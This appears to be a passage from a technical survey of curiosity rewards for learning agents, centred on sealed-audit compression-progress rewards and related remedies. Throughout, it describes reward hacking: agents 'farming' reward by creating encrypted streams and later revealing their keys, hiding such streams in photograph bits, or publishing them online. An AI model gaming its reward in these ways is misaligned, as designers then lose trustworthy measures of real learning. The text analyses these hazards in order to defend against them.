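Researchers have made progress on reasoning about unfinished calculations with logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them over time. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that logical inductors don't mistake the output of a fixed computation for a random event. But the theory doesn't yet give useful estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for a task. No published knowledge-seeking agent appears to use logical induction to separate discoveries about the world from answers it could have calculated. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to a broad class of utility functions that includes knowledge-seeking, but its agents remain idealised.

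Practical systems approximate information gain with learned models. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) explains that the usual methods must maintain a probability distribution over possible environments, which takes a lot of computation and is hard to extend to video games or robotics. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) reports that agents rewarded for information gain explored more thoroughly than agents rewarded for novelty, both in a simple table-based model and in a neural world model.

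The neural version, however, measures how much an observation changes the agent's estimate of the current situation, not its beliefs about the environment's laws. A newly displayed key changes that estimate even when the agent has learned nothing general, so the agent could keep earning reward from new keys indefinitely. The experiments show that information gain can help a limited agent explore, but they didn't test whether such an agent would keep making its own data to earn reward.

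Sunehag instead describes a limited agent's gain in terms of work-reducing information, which he defines as retained information that lowers the least computation needed for the same result. This gives the agent credit for a useful calculation even if an ideal reasoner would already have known the answer. A table of solved chess endgames qualifies because it saves work in later games. A revealed key also saves enormous work, but only for someone who needs to decode that stream. Sunehag concludes that the value of such a resource depends on what it later helps the agent accomplish and on the work needed to obtain and maintain it.

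## Scoring progress on data the agent did not choose

A designer who can't draw a reliable boundary around the agent can instead test what the agent has learned, regardless of where its data come from. The agent may train on any data, including streams from an encryption box, but it earns reward only when its predictions improve on an audit set, a fixed body of test data that it didn't choose. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, prove limits on how far such a reward can overstate real learning, and test the reward on grid puzzles.

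### Why the rewards add up to real improvement

Let E(θ) be the average loss of a model θ on the audit data. The loss on one item is the code length −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. When training changes the model from θₜ₋₁ to θₜ, the agent receives

rₜ = E(θₜ₋₁) − E(θₜ).

A step that makes the model worse brings a negative reward. Over three steps, the total is

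r₁ + r₂ + r₃ = [E(θ₀) − E(θ₁)] + [E(θ₁) − E(θ₂)] + [E(θ₂) − E(θ₃)]

= E(θ₀) − E(θ₃).

The intermediate losses cancel over any number of steps, so the total reward depends only on the first and last losses. If the average loss falls from five bits to three, the agent has earned two units of reward, whatever it trained on and however long it took. Forgetting something and relearning it earns nothing overall, because the negative reward for forgetting cancels the positive reward for relearning.

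Suppose the audit contains photographs, books and weather records. Revealing the key to an encrypted megabyte stream shortens the agent's own compressed history by nearly eight million bits, but it doesn't help the model predict photographs, so the agent earns nothing. If storing keys uses capacity the model needs for predicting photographs, its predictions get worse and the agent loses reward. Training on cellular automata could still earn reward if the audit contained chess games, since such training has improved the prediction of chess moves. Even if the designer put an encrypted stream in the audit, its key would earn reward only once, because the loss on that stream can't fall again.

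Unlike Schmidhuber's measure, the audit loss doesn't include the model's length, so a model that memorised the audit would get a perfect score. Mittal and Gupta therefore require a sealed audit, which the agent can't select or alter, and of which it sees only the scores it receives.

### Audits of limited size

The calculation above uses the average loss over everything the audit's source could produce. A real audit has only n examples, and the loss on these may differ from the true average. Let Δ be the largest such difference for any model the agent could reach. Mittal and Gupta prove that

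total reward ≤ true improvement + 2Δ.

The intermediate models' losses on the examples cancel as before, leaving only those of the first and last models. At worst, the first model's measured loss is too high by Δ and the last model's is too low by Δ, so the examples overstate total progress by at most 2Δ, however long training lasts.

The size of Δ depends on how many different models the agent could end up with. For N possible models and losses between 0 and R, a standard result states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

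Δ ≤ R √(ln(2N/δ) / 2n).

In the grid-puzzle experiments, R was about 4.6 natural units. With 1,000 possible models, 50,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence, Δ is then at most 0.05. A neural network with a million 16-bit parameters has 2¹⁶'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, so the formula would require more than 50 billion examples for the same precision. Training probably reaches only a tiny fraction of those settings, so the real error may be far smaller, but the designer would need another way to show this. Mittal and Gupta acknowledge that the guarantee becomes useless once a model is large enough to memorise the audit. When they trained a model directly on an audit of 24 examples, it appeared to improve by 2.39 units but got worse by 1.50 on fresh examples.

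An agent that gets repeated feedback from the audit can also overfit to it, even if it sees only the scores. In a test with 200 examples, apparent progress exceeded progress on fresh data by 3.24 units, about twice the margin that Mittal and Gupta had calculated. Either standard restrictions on the feedback or a larger audit kept the excess within that margin. The designer therefore has to keep the audit sealed throughout training.

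### Noise in the audit

The agent can earn only a limited reward from noise, even when the noise is part of the audit. No model can encode random data in fewer bits, on average, than the data's entropy. For example, a model that assigns heads a probability of 90 per cent needs an average of about 1.74 bits per flip to encode the results of a fair coin. Once it has learned that the coin is fair, it needs one bit per flip, and further training cannot reduce that. The agent can therefore earn at most about 0.74 bits per flip from this part of the audit.

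### The grid-puzzle experiments

The main experiment used puzzles in the style of ARC, a test in which the solver has to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. A program generated new puzzles from 24 families with learnable rules and eight families of pure noise. Over 5,000 training steps, a scheduler chose which family to train on next and gradually favoured those that had brought the most reward. Mittal and Gupta changed only the reward between versions and ran each version with 20 random seeds. They also tried fixed rules for choosing families, including an "oracle" set up in advance to avoid the noise families.

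The table gives the share of active grid cells that the final model predicted correctly and the share of training samples that came from noise.

| Reward or rule | Accuracy | Samples from noise |
|---|---|---|
| Progress on the audit | 38.7% | 21.9% |
| Prediction error | 33.8% | 50.4% |
| Error in predicting a fixed random network (RND) | 37.1% | 25.1% |
| Prediction error on learned features (ICM) | 34.7% | 17.9% |
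| Families chosen at random | 37.6% | 25.0% |
| Each family in turn | 37.1% | 25.0% |
| Oracle | 39.1% | 0% |

Audit reward clearly avoided the noisy-TV problem, which trapped the agent rewarded for prediction error. Its other advantages were small. Eight of the 32 families are noise, so random choice already limits noise to a quarter of the samples, and audit reward only reduced this to 21.9 per cent. Its accuracy was 1.6 points higher than RND's and 1.1 points higher than random choice's, but even the oracle beat random choice by only 1.5 points, so there was little to gain. The comparison may have favoured audit reward somewhat, because Mittal and Gupta also used a sealed audit to measure final accuracy.

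A separate experiment, more relevant to farming, compared progress on the audit with progress on the agent's own training stream, where each step counts improvement on the data the agent is currently using. Progress on the stream totaled 29 to 30 units, while progress on the audit was 0.72 to 0.74, about a fortieth as much. When the stream was as biased as possible, the model became slightly worse on the audit. Each step on the stream uses different data, so the losses don't cancel, and the agent can improve on its current data while forgetting what it learned from earlier data.

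The agents in these experiments could choose among families of puzzles but couldn't make their own. Nobody appears to have tested audit reward on an agent that could build something like an encryption box. The proof covers such an agent as long as the audit stays sealed, but it doesn't show that the agent would learn much.

Reward on the audit can also rise without any new correct answers. In another test, Mittal and Gupta rescaled a model's confidence in its predictions, which changed its loss but left its accuracy the same in all 20 runs. An agent could therefore earn some reward by correcting its overconfidence. This does improve its predictions, but the reward stops once its confidence is right.

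### Paying for the first steps

An agent that is just starting to learn may earn no reward if its progress is scored on difficult problems. *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (Graves, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) described this drawback when comparing several ways of choosing what a network should practise. One of them, target prediction gain, rewarded each training step by how much it reduced the loss on a new example of the final task. Graves and colleagues found that this measure tended to be noisy, although they thought it might seem the most accurate. It also conflicts with the purpose of a curriculum, because a network that can't yet improve on the hard task should start with an easier one.

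In one experiment, a network had to read a sequence of random items and write it out several times. The task had 169 versions, with up to 13 items and up to 13 repetitions, and the hardest was the target. A network that practised only the target didn't learn it at all. Target prediction gain did somewhat better than choosing versions at random, especially early on, but so did local rewards, which are based on progress on the version just practised. On a set of 20 question-answering tasks, a local reward gave the most consistent benefit. Graves and colleagues concluded that learning progress is "best assessed on a local, rather than global basis".

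That advice is the opposite of using a sealed audit, but the designers supplied every task in these experiments. A network rewarded for local progress could waste time on an unhelpful version of a task, but it couldn't invent new ones endlessly. For an agent that can invent tasks, a designer might include easy, medium and hard items in the audit. The agent would then earn some reward for its first steps, but only for those the designer had anticipated.

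### Weighting data by importance

Looks proposed a different remedy after describing Rayhawk's thought experiment. The agent would still earn reward for compressing its own history, but the designer would decide in advance how important each kind of data is. Progress on a pseudorandom stream would count for nothing, while progress on the knowledge in books or on images of faces would count for something. Looks gives no formula, but the simplest version is

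reward = Σ w(x) × bits saved on x,

where the sum covers the items x in the history and w(x) is the weight of each. With a weight of zero for streams and one for birth records, a revealed seed earns 0 instead of 7,997,872 units, and learning that slightly more boys than girls are born still earns about 2,300. Looks admits that this principle is less elegant than Schmidhuber's but considers it perhaps more practical.

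Looks's account of people also includes the weights. People care about faces and relationships before they have compressed anything, and Looks argues that even music and mathematics come from bodily experience, which makes them worth compressing. This would explain why people find a revealed seed boring however many bits it saves.

It is hard for a machine to recognise which data deserve a weight of zero. Before the reveal, a secure stream looks like noise. A designer who gives no weight to anything that looks like noise would also exclude the birth records, because they look almost exactly like coin flips until the agent discovers the ratio. The designer could wait for the reveal and then set the weight of any stream that a generator can reproduce to zero. But the agent can mix such a stream with data that have a positive weight. A million-pixel photograph of a face has three colour values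 per pixel, and changing the last bit of each value makes no visible difference. The agent could replace these three million bits with a pseudorandom stream and reveal the seed later. The image would still show a face, so the agent would earn nearly three million units.

The designer could instead weight data by their origin and give no weight to images that the agent has altered. This requires deciding what counts as the agent's own work, as with the telescope and the encryption box. A sealed audit avoids the problem by listing the items that count. In effect, it gives each listed item a positive weight and everything else, including an altered photograph, a weight of zero. Looks's weights are easier to manipulate, but they allow the agent to earn reward from a book written after the designer chose the weights.

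### Weights from human writing

Language models can now supply such weights without anyone writing a list. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) start with an agent that normally practises the tasks on which its success rate is changing fastest. They also have a language model judge which tasks people would find interesting, and multiply the chance of choosing a boring one by 0.001. They argue that hand-written formulas for interestingness keep failing because of Goodhart's law.

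The researchers tested the method in Crafter, a simple two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones, such as collecting a set number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 that the agent could never complete. A typical agent that chose tasks at random learned three of the interesting tasks. One guided by learning progress alone learned nine, and one that also used the language model's judgements learned 14. This last agent also learned more tasks in total, 82 compared with 55 for learning progress alone, although it rarely practised the boring ones.

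This is good evidence that human judgement, as captured by a language model, can stop an agent from wasting time on trivial variations. The language model did almost as well as a perfect set of labels. But Zhang and colleagues wrote the boring tasks themselves, and no agent was rewarded for making a worthless task look interesting. A proposer would have that incentive if its reward depended on the language model judging its tasks interesting.

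### Who chooses

Both remedies bring back the human judgement that Schmidhuber's formula was meant to make unnecessary. The formula has no list of worthwhile subjects, and an agent could in principle use it in any world. With an audit, someone has to decide what the agent should become better at predicting and how much weight each subject gets. If the audit reports an average loss and the designer doubles the share of chess games in it, learning about chess earns twice as much reward. Mittal and Gupta state that their theorem doesn't guarantee that the audit contains everything its users care about.

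*What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) splits mathematicians' interest in results into a shared part and a subjective part, and finds that most of it is shared. Surprisingly, the subfields of mathematics don't have their own weights, although individual authors and different mathematical practices do. A designer of an artificial mathematician could therefore base the weights on judgements that many mathematicians would accept, rather than choose them arbitrarily.

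Even when people agree, their judgement may not be right for a machine. Herrmann and Schmidhuber argue that an agent with truly open-ended curiosity probably has to recognise possible progress in areas "that human intuition has not yet charted". An audit or a set of weights can reward progress there only if that progress also helps with something on the designer's list.

### When the audit is mastered

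With a fixed audit, an agent's total reward is at most the difference between the first model's loss and the lowest loss the agent can reach. As the agent approaches that limit, the reward left to earn shrinks to nothing, while the amount it could lose grows. If learning a new subject might raise the model's loss on the audit, an agent at the limit can only lose reward by trying, so it has a reason to stop learning altogether. Schmidhuber's agent would instead become bored with the old data and look for new data.

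Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, prove a related limit for an agent that seeks external reward. The agent has an endless row of switches, and each one that is on adds a fixed but unknown amount to the reward. These amounts average −1, and only about one switch in six is worth turning on. At every step, the agent chooses a finite set of switches to turn on and sees the total reward plus random error. Zhu and Van Roy measure the agent's learning as the minimum information about the switches needed to earn the same reward. If the agent only ever considers the first 100 switches, this measure can never exceed 100 bits, because each choice consists of 100 yes-or-no decisions. If it gradually considers more switches, its useful information can keep growing in proportion to time.

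Zhu and Van Roy also show that gathering information isn't enough for open-ended learning. In a world with infinitely many options whose values are unrelated, an agent can keep learning new facts at a steady rate, while the information that helps it earn more reward grows only with the logarithm of time. Similarly, each new encryption key is new information but doesn't help with anything else. The agent needs learning targets that keep expanding and remain useful. Their solution requires the designer to supply the sequence of targets in advance, which they consider a limitation. Their results also cover only worlds in which the agent's actions don't change the situation it faces next.

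A reward that runs out is useful when the agent also has an outside task, because it eventually stops being much of a distraction. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, study rewards for increases in some quantity, of which audit reward is an example. They prove that if the quantity never falls and has an upper limit, the added reward eventually becomes too small to distract the agent from its task more than negligibly. Their example is a simulated car that has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to reach the top. When the agent received reward for its distance from the bottom, it learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting reward. When it received reward only for exceeding its greatest distance so far, it learned to reach the goal sooner than it did without extra reward.

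### Refreshing the audit

Lidayan and colleagues suggest basing curiosity reward on the best accuracy a model has reached so far on a fixed set of observations. To prevent stagnation, they would refresh the set regularly, but only between attempts at the outside task. Whether this restores open-ended curiosity depends on what the designer puts in the new set.

Once the agent has mastered a data source, it has nothing more to learn from new examples from that source. Fresh examples make overfitting harder, but the agent's total reward then combines scores from several samples, each with its own error. With K samples, the margin in the theorem grows from 2Δ to as much as 2KΔ. If Δ is 0.05, a hundred samples could add up to ten units of false reward, more than the largest possible loss in the grid-puzzle experiments. The errors would usually partly cancel, but the margin can now grow as training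 continues.

New kinds of data can restore curiosity because they give the agent something else to learn, but the rewards then no longer add up to one overall improvement. If the audit switches from chess to weather and later back to chess, the agent can forget chess while only weather counts, then earn the same reward again by relearning it. Changing the audit data also removes the protection for the outside task in Lidayan and colleagues' proof. The proof relies on there being a last time that the measured quantity rises noticeably, and with an endless series of new sets there may never be one.

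The designer can prevent repeated payment by keeping all the old items and adding new ones. Each pair of models has to face the same version of the audit, and the score has to be the sum of the losses instead of their average. The total reward is then

Σ [loss on item i when it joined the audit − loss on item i now].

For each item, the agent receives reward only for what it has learned about the item since it was added, and it loses reward for forgetting. Reward still depends on improvement, but the total no longer has a fixed ceiling and can grow without limit as long as new items are added. However, measuring each new model takes longer as the audit grows.

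Schmidhuber's history is a similar growing audit, but it isn't sealed and the agent helps choose the items. Protection against farming therefore depends on who supplies the new data. If the designer takes it from newly published web pages, an agent with internet access could publish encrypted streams and then learn their keys. If it comes from a source the agent can't influence, such as a telescope it doesn't control, farming is impossible while the audit stays sealed. The designer then has to keep deciding what to add, and the agent can earn curiosity reward only for learning about things the designer has thought to measure.
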